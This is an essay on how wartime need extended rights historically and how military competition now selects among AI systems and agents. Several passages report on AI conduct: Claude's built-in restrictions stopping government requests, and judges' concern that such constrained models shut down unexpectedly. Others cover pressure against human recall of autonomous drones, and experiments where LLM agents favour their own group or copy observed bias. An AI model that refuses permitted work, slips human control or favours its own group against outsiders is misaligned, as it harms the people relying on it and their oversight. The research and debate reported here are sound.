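The Union went to war in 1861 to stop the southern slave states from seceding, and at first its army turned Black volunteers away. In January 1863, President Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation declared the slaves in rebel territory free and opened the army to Black men. Nearly 180,000 served, according to the Freedmen and Southern Society Project, or about 9% of all Union soldiers.

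Black soldiers in the Union army bargained over the terms of their service. *Slave Emancipation Through the Prism of Archives Records* (Reidy, 1997) quotes Corporal James Gooding, who asked Lincoln why men who had done a soldier's duty could not have a soldier's pay. Congress granted equal pay in 1864, and in March 1865 it freed the wives and children of Black soldiers. That same month, weeks before it collapsed, even the Confederacy, which had seceded to protect slavery, authorised the recruitment of Black soldiers.

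Black leaders next demanded the vote. At an 1864 convention in Syracuse, New York, they asked whether men good enough to use bullets were not good enough to use ballots (Smithsonian Magazine, 2021). Many white soldiers came to agree. In *Let Our Ballots Secure What Our Bullets Have Won*, Weaver (2022) compared referendums on Black suffrage in Iowa and Wisconsin from before the war with others from 1865 and 1868. He estimates that support rose about 31 percentage points more among white veterans than among men who had stayed at home. Nobody recorded individual ballots, so he inferred this from how the change in each township's support varied with its enlistment rate.

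Republican politicians had a selfish reason to support Black suffrage, since Black southerners would vote for them. But Weaver points out that party leaders feared losing the North over the issue, and that local activists forced it on them. He also found that soldiers whose companies lost more men in battle were more likely to be Republicans in 1874 than other soldiers in the same regiment. Chance largely determined which companies in a line of battle suffered most, so combat itself probably changed the soldiers' politics.

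The veterans based their reasoning on loyalty. One soldier wrote that the slaves had been "our only friends" and were therefore entitled to freedom. In a sample of Wisconsin's Republican newspapers, 85% argued that Black men had earned the vote by their loyalty.

### After the army left

Constitutional amendments ended slavery, made Black Americans citizens and, in 1870, barred states from denying the vote because of race. But freed people had already lost other gains. According to Reidy, the government distributed land to freed families on Edisto Island, South Carolina, during the war, then ordered them in October 1865 to return it to its former owners.

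Black Southerners' votes depended on federal troops. After the army's occupation of the South ended in 1877, white supremacists used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to drive Black voters from politics. *The State, War-Making & Democratization in the United States* (Lieberman, 2025) calls this one of the only times that such a large group has lost the vote after gaining it. In 1898, armed white men overthrew the elected government of Wilmington, North Carolina, and President McKinley declined to intervene. The main Union veterans' organisation admitted Black members but did not answer their pleas to oppose lynching and segregation.

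Klinkner and Smith, in *The Unsteady March*, see a pattern in this. They argue that the United States has made substantial progress towards racial equality only when three conditions coincided:

- A large war required the mobilisation of Black Americans.
- The nature of the enemy led the country's leaders to justify the war in democratic and egalitarian terms.
- A protest movement at home pressed those leaders to live up to their words.

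They find three such periods: after the Revolutionary War, after the Civil War, and from 1941 to 1968. By their account, periods of progress lasting 10 to 15 years were followed by 60 to 75 years of stagnation or decline.

Three cases can't establish a law, and Klinkner and Smith call their answer only suggestive. They also don't claim that the conditions guarantee progress. President Wilson said the First World War would make the world safe for democracy, and about 380,000 Black Americans served in it, yet white mobs attacked Black neighbourhoods across the country in 1919.

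In an analysis of wartime surveys, White (2016) found that racial prejudice among white Americans declined somewhat during the Second World War, but their support for egalitarian policies generally did not grow. Their opposition to a federal law against lynching seems to have increased. The war probably did more for civil rights by strengthening Black organisations and embarrassing the government than by changing white opinion.

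### Women's votes and the First World War

Women's suffrage is a better test because many countries adopted it within a few years of each other. If governments gave women the vote in return for war work, countries that fought should have acted sooner than those that stayed neutral. The table gives the year women gained the vote in national elections.

| | By 1921 | In the 1940s or later |
|---|---|---|
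| Fought in the war | Britain (1918), Canada (1918), Germany (1918), United States (1920) | France (1944), Italy (1945), Belgium (1948) |
| Neutral | Denmark (1915), Netherlands (1919), Sweden (1921) | Switzerland (1971) |

New Zealand, Finland and Norway gave women the vote before the First World War. France lost about 1.4 million soldiers in the war, while women ran its farms and worked in its munitions factories. Its lower house voted for women's suffrage in 1919, but the Senate rejected it in 1922, partly because anticlerical senators feared that women would vote as priests told them.

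In Britain, electoral reform began because soldiers serving away from home no longer met the residence requirement for voting. This gave suffragists an opening after decades of campaigning. The 1918 Act excluded women under 30, including many of the munitions workers whom politicians had praised. Parliament gave women the vote on equal terms in 1928, long after wartime demand for their labour had ended. In the United States, Wilson told the Senate in 1918 that women's suffrage was essential to winning the war. The Senate rejected the suffrage amendment the next day and approved it only in 1919, after the fighting had ended.

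Canada came closest to openly trading the right to vote for support for the war. Its Wartime Elections Act of 1917 gave the vote to soldiers' close female relatives, who were likely to favour conscription, and took it from many citizens born in enemy countries.

The war also affected some neutral countries. In Sweden, the German revolution of November 1918 frightened conservatives into accepting electoral reform. The war seems to have hastened women's suffrage in several countries, mainly where a strong movement had already built support for it, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for suffrage.

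### Service that earned little

France recruited about 170,000 West Africans during the First World War. In 1916 Blaise Diagne, who represented Senegal in the French parliament, won a law confirming the citizenship of people from four coastal towns. In return, they had to do the same military service as other citizens. Most African soldiers came from outside these towns and remained subjects rather than citizens.

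On 1 December 1944, French forces opened fire on West African soldiers at Thiaroye, a camp near Dakar. The men had fought for France in 1940, spent years as German prisoners, and were demanding their back pay. The army reported 35 deaths, but some historians put the number in the hundreds. Courts then convicted 34 of the survivors. By then the Allies had liberated most of France, and the army was already replacing African soldiers at the front with white recruits.

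Military service brought colonial subjects some gains. In 1946, African deputies in Paris won a law extending citizenship to all colonial subjects, though most still could not vote on equal terms. But from 1959 France froze the pensions of veterans from colonies that became independent, and these pensions fell far behind those of French veterans.

Jha (2023) suggests that such bargains were narrow partly because elites in a limited war can buy off a military caste instead of sharing rights with everyone. British recruiters in India, for instance, favoured so-called martial races, groups they considered natural soldiers.

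War can also take rights away. *War and Rights* (Rousseau, 2019) contrasts the pressure to restrict liberties under threat with the pressure to extend rights when a state must mobilise its people. The American treatment of people of Japanese descent after Pearl Harbor in 1941 fits this contrast. On the mainland, where they were a small minority, the government confined about 120,000 of them, most of them citizens. In Hawaii, where the attack had taken place, they made up more than a third of the population and much of the workforce, and the authorities interned fewer than 2,000. Thousands of Japanese American men then fought for the United States, some of them volunteers from the camps, but Congress did not compensate surviving internees until 1988.

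### What happens when the need ends?

If governments granted rights only in exchange for service, they should have withdrawn them once they no longer needed the service. Taxes on the rich fit this prediction. Scheve and Stasavage found that top rates fell in the later twentieth century even as total tax revenue grew from 20% of national output in 1950 to 43%. Black southerners' votes, the freed families' land and African veterans' pensions also fit the prediction.

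Women have kept the vote, and so have western European men, even though their countries no longer need them as soldiers. *The Future of Conscription* describes how those countries stopped relying on mass armies and then abolished the draft. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth write, in a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution, that war "has stopped functioning as a democratizing force", and Ferejohn worries about what automated warfare will do to democracy. So far, the end of mass armies has done more to prevent people from gaining new rights in return for wartime service than to take away rights already won.

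Military need can win people a right, but they need votes, courts or organisation to keep it. This probably explains why women kept the vote and Black southerners lost it. Women were about half the electorate everywhere, so a party that tried to disenfranchise them would have risked destroying itself. Black southerners faced armed opponents and relied for protection on a federal government that lost interest.

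### Outsiders or new insiders?

Most of these wartime gains brought more people into the group without changing how its members treated outsiders. Union soldiers supported Black suffrage because Black Americans had proved loyal, and Canada's law gave the vote to soldiers' families while taking it from immigrants the government distrusted. In November 1864, a few months after Congress granted Black soldiers equal pay, Union cavalry killed well over a hundred Cheyenne and Arapaho at Sand Creek in Colorado, most of them women, children and old people.

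Excluded people often made a broader argument, one that would also protect those who had never served an army. In January 1865, Black residents of Nashville petitioned for freedom and the vote. They mentioned their support for the government in peace and war, but they claimed freedom first as a natural right that God had given to "all races and tribes".

The British campaign against the slave trade shows that such an argument could succeed without military need. In 1792 about 400,000 people signed petitions against the trade, most of whom had nothing to gain from its victims. Parliament banned it in 1807, and the navy spent decades intercepting slave ships. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it. War helped in 1806, when abolitionists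 won a partial ban by presenting it as a blow against France. But the campaign is much better evidence of concern for outsiders than any wartime bargain, because Britain did not need enslaved Africans to fight for it in return. Even so, when Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it paid £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

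## What do armies now select for in AI systems?

Armies now choose among AI systems as they have long chosen among rifles and recruits, and their choices help determine which systems become common. Soldiers copy designs that succeed in combat and abandon those that fail. Ministries keep some suppliers and drop others. States that adopt effective systems may gain power at the expense of states that don't. The evidence of selection is strongest for designs, since a drone's camera often records whether it hit its target, and weakest for states, since nobody has yet shown that AI determined which side won a war.

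### Why the makers' intentions may not matter

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe explained how competition could favour some technologies whatever their makers intended. People invent and adopt tools for many reasons, including curiosity, prestige and moral conviction. But societies whose tools make them richer or stronger in war tend to displace other societies or be imitated by them. Over time, the technologies that remain in use are those that help a society compete. Dafoe calls this military-economic adaptationism. It resembles the argument theorists of cultural group selection make about norms.

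Suppose two rival armies both prefer to test every new AI system for a year before using it. If one cuts testing to a month, it fields each system 11 months before the other, so the other cuts its testing to a month too. Neither army then has an advantage, and both rely on systems they have barely tested.

Dafoe argues that competition constrains whole societies over long periods much more than it constrains one laboratory or government in a given year, so choices can still matter. A society without close rivals also has more freedom. Japan made little progress in firearms during two centuries of peace under the Tokugawa shoguns, then rearmed in a hurry after American warships arrived in 1853.

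AI may not spread because states without it are eliminated. Fazal found that a state's power was only weakly related to its survival, and states have seldom disappeared since 1945. Governments are more likely to copy their rivals, or to prepare for a race they fear losing. Such preparation is design rather than selection, though it can favour the same traits.

### A strategy built on speed

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, signed an AI strategy for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The strategy describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and requires officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

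In AI research, alignment means making a system pursue what the people responsible for it intend. The memo doesn't define the word, which could conceivably mean agreement between offices. The Decoder, a technology news site, reads it as referring to AI systems and reports that the US Navy's strategy repeats the trade-off. On either reading, the memo treats delay as the greater danger but doesn't estimate either risk.

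The memo also changes how the department chooses AI systems:

- Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release, which becomes a "primary procurement criterion".
- Within 180 days, every contract for AI services must include "any lawful use" language, and the department must use models free of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications.
- Measures of usage and of "mission impact" will mainly decide which AI projects get more money and which ones the department retires.
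- Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.
- A monthly board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The memo lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove.

Hegseth calls these expectations "AI fitness standards". A critic in the magazine Inkstick objects that the strategy measures success by adoption rate rather than reliability or performance. That is a little unfair, because the memo also asks for field experiments and measures of mission impact. But usage is much easier to count than impact. According to The Decoder, daily users of GenAI.mil, the department's main platform for generative AI, rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, but that count doesn't measure whether any of them made better decisions.

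### Anthropic's refusal

The "any lawful use" rule soon led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology from the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

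On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Hegseth acted under two laws. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and President Trump banned its products across the government.

The department's main argument was about Anthropic's control over Claude. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that the company could alter Claude's guardrails and its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked the episode to the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael said it made him wonder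 whether Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote kill switch.

Anthropic's reasons were partly practical. The company said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

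Other suppliers accepted the department's terms. Elon Musk's xAI agreed to all lawful uses shortly before Anthropic's deadline, and OpenAI announced an agreement within a day of the deadline. Google followed in April. OpenAI said that its contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, and that it kept control of its own safety systems. If so, the department was willing to buy from a company that stated similar limits. It would not accept a contract that let Anthropic prohibit a use the government considered lawful.

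### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March. In Washington, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the other. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed a financial loss to one company against judicial control over how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

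Lin struck down the first designation on 27 August. She accepted that the department was free to choose its suppliers, but found that it had punished Anthropic for criticising the government. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) quotes her as doubting the department's motives partly because it kept pursuing work with Anthropic after declaring it a risk. Officials who really feared sabotage would have been unlikely to do that.

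On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, interpreted a broader law, which covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. He held that the law's definition of this risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He also held that the absence of a kill switch did not settle the matter, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department can't keep using old ones.

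The majority also relied on its finding that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. He concluded that the President and the Secretary of War must balance the competing risks.

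Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby verbs in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it meant deliberate subversion, not "honest and upfront enforcement" of contract restrictions. She added that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) records that the case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because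 since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

The government's best argument applies whether or not Anthropic is trustworthy. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, says a company can decline the government's business but shouldn't have "a private veto over lawful operations" once the military depends on it. Voters can remove a president but not a supplier's chief executive. This is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude or to punish the company beyond ending its contract.

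The penalty matters for selection because a company that loses only one customer over a principle can still prosper by serving others, and its way of building models survives. Anthropic says the March designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. If other companies expect the same treatment, they may give up such terms before anyone asks them to. But the military isn't the main customer for general-purpose models, so armies mostly choose among models that civilian demand has already shaped. The January strategy itself attributes the pace of military AI to commercial innovation.

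### Points for hits

Ukraine has built something closer to a selection process for weapons. Its Army of Drones Bonus scheme, trialled in 2024, awards points to units that upload video of their hits. Analysts in Kyiv check each video, and units then spend their points on drones, ground robots and jamming equipment in an online shop called Brave1 Market. Units had ordered more than $2 billion of equipment through it by November 2026, Mukhina (2026) reported for the news site Euromaidan Press.

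Officials disclosed some of the values in 2025, before the government classified them. The figures below come from the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, the Ukrainian news agency UNN, and The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026).

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Rocket launcher destroyed | up to 50 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 |
| Tank damaged | 20 |
| Soldier killed | 2 at first, then 6, then 12 |
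| Soldier captured with a drone | 120 |

The ministry changes the values to steer what units attack. In September 2025, when Russia was increasingly attacking with small groups of infantry and keeping its vehicles back, it doubled the points for killing Russian soldiers. *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) describes three later changes. In March 2026 an "innovation multiplier" added points for new ways of using unmanned systems, to spread good tactics. In April the ministry made killing a drone operator worth twice as much as killing an infantryman. On 4 December it announced that short-range air defence units would earn five times as many points for shooting down a jet-powered attack drone as for a propeller-driven one.

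Mykhailo Fedorov, who launched the scheme and is now defence minister, called it "a kind of self-reinforcing cycle", because units that kill more infantry get more drones to kill infantry with. Suppose two units start with 100 drones each. One unit's design hits 40% of the time, the other's hits 20% of the time, and each hit earns enough points for two new drones. After using all their drones, the first unit has 80 new ones and the second has 40. After a second round, they have 64 and 16. The better design's share of all drones has risen from 50% to 80%, although neither design has improved.

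In practice the effect is weaker, because the points only add to the drones that units get through ordinary supply. If the army also gave each unit 50 drones per round, the better design would make up 64% of the total after two rounds and level off at 75%. Units can also buy what their more successful neighbours use, which would make the better design spread faster.

The scheme selects for whatever earns points. One soldier complained to the BBC that units spend too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some deliberately attack vehicles that are already disabled. The points' effect on the war is also hard to judge. Ukrainian officials said drones killed or incapacitated more than 35,200 Russian troops in April 2026. The Washington Post attributes the toll partly to the higher rewards and partly to Russia sending masses of men at Ukrainian positions.

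### Are prisoners worth more than kills?

Ukraine's points scheme rewards taking prisoners. In both sets of figures that officials gave, a capture earned ten times as many points as a kill, because Ukraine can exchange Russian prisoners for its own captured soldiers. This fits earlier wars, in which governments treated prisoners better when the enemy held some of their soldiers.

A separate system of cash bonuses, in force since June 2026, has a smaller gap. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine offers cash rewards for capturing Russian soldiers and close-combat kills* (2026) reports bonuses of 100,000 hryvnias (about $2,225) for a prisoner and 15,000 for a confirmed kill at close quarters. The troops involved in a capture share the reward, so if seven men take one prisoner, each gets about 14,300 hryvnias, slightly less than the bonus for a kill.

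Even at ten to one, the reward may have little effect on most drone attacks, since an exploding drone can't escort anyone back. The Washington Post describes a video from April in which a Russian soldier throws up his hands and starts to run as the drone reaches him. A second video shows his body, and the unit submitted both for points. Machines can capture soldiers, however. President Zelensky said in April that Ukrainian drones and ground robots had taken a position on their own and that its defenders had surrendered. Operations like that would also reduce a state's need for soldiers.

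### How jamming favours autonomy

Russia and Ukraine both jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. In 2024 a Ukrainian official said that most units flying small attack drones were hitting only 30–50% of their targets, and new pilots as few as 10%, mainly because of jamming. The official predicted that drones with AI would hit about 80%, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Guidance software that raised the hit rate from 40% to 80% would be worth buying as long as it less than doubled the price of a drone.

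The software has spread since then. Trench Art, a website about the war, reports that small quadcopters began using AI on a large scale in 2025 to steer themselves at the end of an attack, and that longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot says that without AI his unit could not have hit what looked like a tank 20 kilometres away. Euromaidan Press (2026) explains that some long-range drones also navigate without satellite signals by comparing roads, rivers and other features in their camera footage with stored satellite images. Near the target, software takes over from the pilot and identifies military equipment in the live video.

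Russian jamming defeated drones that needed a pilot for the whole flight, so Ukrainian units switched to drones that didn't. This is the best current example of Dafoe's argument, because drones became more autonomous without anyone having to want autonomous weapons. In most cases a person still chooses the target and the software completes the attack, so the evidence shows selection for autonomy in the final approach, but not yet for machines that decide whom to kill.

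A drone's final approach is the last chance to call off its attack. A pilot watching the video might notice a child or a white flag and steer the drone away. Once jamming has cut the link, the pilot can't intervene, and a drone that aborted its attack whenever it lost contact would be easy to defeat. Jamming therefore probably selects against the ability to recall a weapon, even if every commander would like to have it.

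### Commanders want control

Commanders have strong reasons to avoid unpredictable weapons. A missile that hits its own side is worse than no missile, and an officer can't plan around a system that may refuse an order halfway through an operation. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also required realistic testing to show that such weapons would work as expected against an enemy who adapts.

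Both sides of the Anthropic case were concerned about Claude's unpredictability. The company wanted to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons because it was too unreliable, and the government wanted it out of its systems because it could not be sure what the model would do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". These objections apply to every current large language model, including those of the suppliers that accepted the "any lawful use" terms, because accepting them removes one source of refusals but doesn't make a model more predictable.

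Armies also want systems that nobody else can control. An enemy could jam a drone's link or feed it false satellite signals, and, as Michael argued, a supplier could change the model. A military could protect itself from its supplier by keeping a fixed copy of a model. But the January strategy requires the newest models within 30 days of release, so the department must keep trusting whoever trains them and has little time to test how each new version behaves.

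Speed has an advantage over caution because successes appear long before rare failures. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in every 1,000 missions. A unit that uses it 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing no disaster, and will report that it works. A selection process based on field results can therefore favour a dangerous system for a long time. The problem is worse for software that advises on targets or campaign plans, where a bad suggestion may look reasonable for years, than for a drone, whose misses show up on video the same day.

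### Promises of human control

Governments say they want to keep people in charge of AI. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The two governments did put a narrower promise in writing in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

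A promise to keep humans involved is easy to make because commanders already want control over their own weapons. It is also so vague that a drone arguably satisfies it if a pilot picks the target before losing contact, and a planning system might satisfy it if an officer approves its recommendations every few seconds.

At the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, a group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement and is due to report to a treaty review conference in November 2026. Some states want a binding ban on weapons that people can't meaningfully control, but the group works by consensus, so a single military power can block a text. A General Assembly committee, which needs only a majority, backed a resolution on such weapons in November 2025 by 156 votes to five, with the United States and Russia among the five. Dafoe's account would predict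 their opposition, since the states with the most to gain from a weapon have the least reason to give it up. A rule that also bound their rivals could still suit them, though, as the norm against conquest did.

### Which traits are winning?

The evidence covers a few years, one large war and one procurement dispute, so some of the traits in the table are better supported than others.

| Trait | Direction of pressure | What supports this |
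|---|---|---|
| Completing an attack despite jamming | Favoured | Evidence: the software spread through Ukraine's drones after jamming cut hit rates |
| Rapid adoption and updating | Favoured | Evidence that US policy rewards it; its effect on the quality of systems is inference |
| Suppliers' power to prohibit lawful uses | Disfavoured | Evidence: the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and signed with suppliers that accepted its terms |
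| Refusal by the model itself | Disfavoured | Evidence that refusals counted against Claude in court; that suppliers will train them away is inference |
| Predictability and obedience | Favoured | Evidence that commanders and judges want them; that armies can recognise them in a new model is inference |
| Resistance to interference | Favoured | Evidence for drones; inference for models that suppliers keep updating |
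| Recall after launch | Disfavoured where jamming is heavy | Inference |
| Freedom from rare, serious failures | Weakly favoured | Inference |
| Mercy towards enemies | Favoured when prisoners are useful | Evidence for the rewards; their effect on how units fight is inference |

Most of the favoured traits make a system more useful to its own side, and the only reward for sparing an enemy depends on his value in a prisoner exchange. A drone pilot who holds fire because the figure on the screen might be a farmer has no video of a hit to upload, so he earns no points. Such restraint has to come from law, orders or the pilot's conscience. Whether AI systems become more hostile to outsiders when their groups compete is a separate question, and experiments with groups of AI agents offer a more direct test of it than contracts and drone videos.

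## How do AI agents behave when their groups compete?

Researchers have run two kinds of experiment on competition between AI agents. In the first, the result of the contest changes the agents, because the winners are copied or training reinforces whatever helped them win. In the second, researchers put a finished model into a contest and record what it does, without changing it. Only the first kind can show selection at work. The second can still reveal the habits that today's models would bring to a conflict, which are the variation an army would be choosing from.

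### How team games trained cooperation

In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published agents that had learned to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams each try to steal the other's flag and carry it home. DeepMind trained 30 agents together over about 450,000 games, mixing them as teammates and opponents. Each agent learned by trial and error, using its own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag. DeepMind replaced agents that lost too often with altered copies of better ones, so the internal rewards that helped agents win tended to be passed on.

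The agents learned to follow a teammate and to guard their base, although nobody had programmed them to work together. In a survey, people who had played with them rated them as more collaborative than human players. An opponent in one game could be a teammate in the next, so this cooperation developed without a lasting enemy.

OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the five-a-side game Dota 2 in the same year, left less to selection. Its designers decided how much each player should value its teammates, using a setting called team spirit, or τ:

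player's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team's average reward

They started with a low value of team spirit, τ, so that each player could learn which of its own actions earned rewards, and then raised it towards 1. If a move loses a player 4 points and earns a teammate 9, the average over the five players rises by 1, so the player's reward changes by −4 × (1 − τ) + τ, or −4 + 5τ. The move increases the player's reward only if team spirit is above 0.8.

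OpenAI also subtracted the other team's average reward, to stop the two teams from finding ways to both gain. If the same move lowers the opponents' total reward by 5 points, their average falls by 1, which adds 1 to the player's reward. The sacrifice is then worthwhile whenever team spirit is above 0.6. As in Choi and Bowles's simulation, self-sacrifice and hostility to the other side support each other. But here the designers wrote both into the reward, so the system's success doesn't show that competition would have produced either.

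### Programs that fight in Core War

Core War is a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share one computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify warriors, and kept the modified versions that fought better. In each round they evolved a new warrior against the champions of earlier rounds, then added it to the opponents for the next round. Selection acted on the warriors, while the language model stayed the same.

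A warrior scored less the longer its opponents survived, because the warriors still running at each moment split a fixed amount equally. If two warriors both lasted the whole battle, each scored 1. If one crashed the other halfway through, it scored 1.5 and the other scored 0.5. A warrior could never gain by leaving an opponent alone, and the reward had no equivalent of trade or surrender.

Warriors that GPT-4.1 mini wrote without evolution beat only 1.7% of human-written ones on average. Evolving a warrior against a single human-written opponent produced a specialist that beat or tied with about 28% of the human-written warriors on average. Over many rounds against a growing list of opponents, the warriors became better at fighting enemies they had never met, and one beat 80% of the human-written warriors. The most successful designs ran many processes at once, so an enemy had to stop all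 of them.

Kumar and colleagues ran the whole process 96 times from different starting warriors. Champions from different runs came to behave more alike, but their code did not become more similar. Dafoe expects competition to push different designers of military technology towards the same capabilities, and this is a small-scale case of that. The convergence was weak and appeared only in the average over many runs. Each warrior also fought alone, so the experiment can't show whether competition makes agents cooperate with their own side.

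### Selection without rival groups

Other experiments select among cooperative and selfish agents without war between groups. Many use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

Whether AI agents become more cooperative depends on the model they are built on. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an earlier study by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents could donate to one another and the top half of each generation survived to advise the next. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o. The study had no comparison group whose survivors were chosen regardless of success, so the advice may have drifted in one direction without selection. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation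 in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which simulated selection in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

Large groups did worse than small ones in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked three models to write strategies for games in which many players share a resource or a common fund. They then simulated 512 users who copied the model and attitude (selfish or collective) of more successful users. Selfish strategies took over when the games had 64 players.

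In one of these games, each player can keep 1 point or put it into a fund that doubles it and shares it equally among everyone. A contributor gets back half a point in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. In a pair, a player can also punish a defector by defecting in the next round, but in an anonymous group of 64, doing so would punish everyone. This is the free-rider problem Hume described in his meadow example, and there was no rival group to conquer the groups that failed to solve it.

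### Language models on rival teams

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) added a rival group to test a theory that humans cooperate reliably when repeated interaction and competition between groups are combined, but not with either alone. Six copies of the same small model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas under three sets of rules. In the first, there were no teams, and each agent sought the highest personal score. In the second, two teams of three competed for the highest team score, and agents played only against the other team. In the third, agents played against both teammates and rivals, and sought both a high team score and a high personal score. The table shows how often they cooperated.

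| Model | No teams | Matches with rivals only | Matches with teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14b | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most under the third set of rules, as the theory predicts. The increase came mainly from matches between teammates, and Phi4 had the widest gap between cooperation with teammates and cooperation with rivals. Cogito hardly distinguished between the two, and it also scored worst on questions about how the game worked.

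The overall cooperation rates could rise without rivalry making the agents more cooperative. Under the third set of rules, six of the 15 matches were between teammates. If Phi4 agents had kept cooperating with rivals 13% of the time, and all matches were equally long, a rate of 88% with teammates would produce the overall 43%.

The instructions also made it easy to cooperate with a teammate. Two cooperators earned 6 points for their team, one cooperator and one defector earned 5, and two defectors earned 2. An agent that cared about the team score should therefore have cooperated whatever its teammate did. To find out whether the rival team affected cooperation, Tonini and Galke would have needed a version of the game with a team score and no rival.

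### Do attacked groups close ranks?

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested whether 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models favor their own group over another. Eight agents, split into two groups with arbitrary names, spent ten rounds dividing points among themselves. Each then divided 10 points among a member of its own group, a member of the other group and itself. A group name alone typically made an agent give its own group about 2 points more than the other. The record of earlier rounds widened that gap by roughly 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the OpenAI models.

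Chen then replaced the real records with invented ones. When the record showed everyone sharing equally, favouritism almost disappeared. When it showed an agent's own group favouring the other side, all 18 models did the same. The agents were copying the conduct they had observed. In live play, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 shared evenly from the start, so they had no favouritism to copy. When given an invented record of groups favouring themselves, GPT-6 Astra favoured its own side by 5.6 points and Opus 5.5 by 0.8.

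In another test on the OpenAI models, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds. If these models had absorbed a human tendency to rally under attack, favouritism should have risen. It rose by 2.4 points in GPT-4o and fell by 2.0 in GPT-5.1, with no general change across the models. When Chen added a neutral third group and let agents give up 3 of their 10 points to leave, every GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra agent under attack left. Most agents that left, whatever the model, joined the neutral group.

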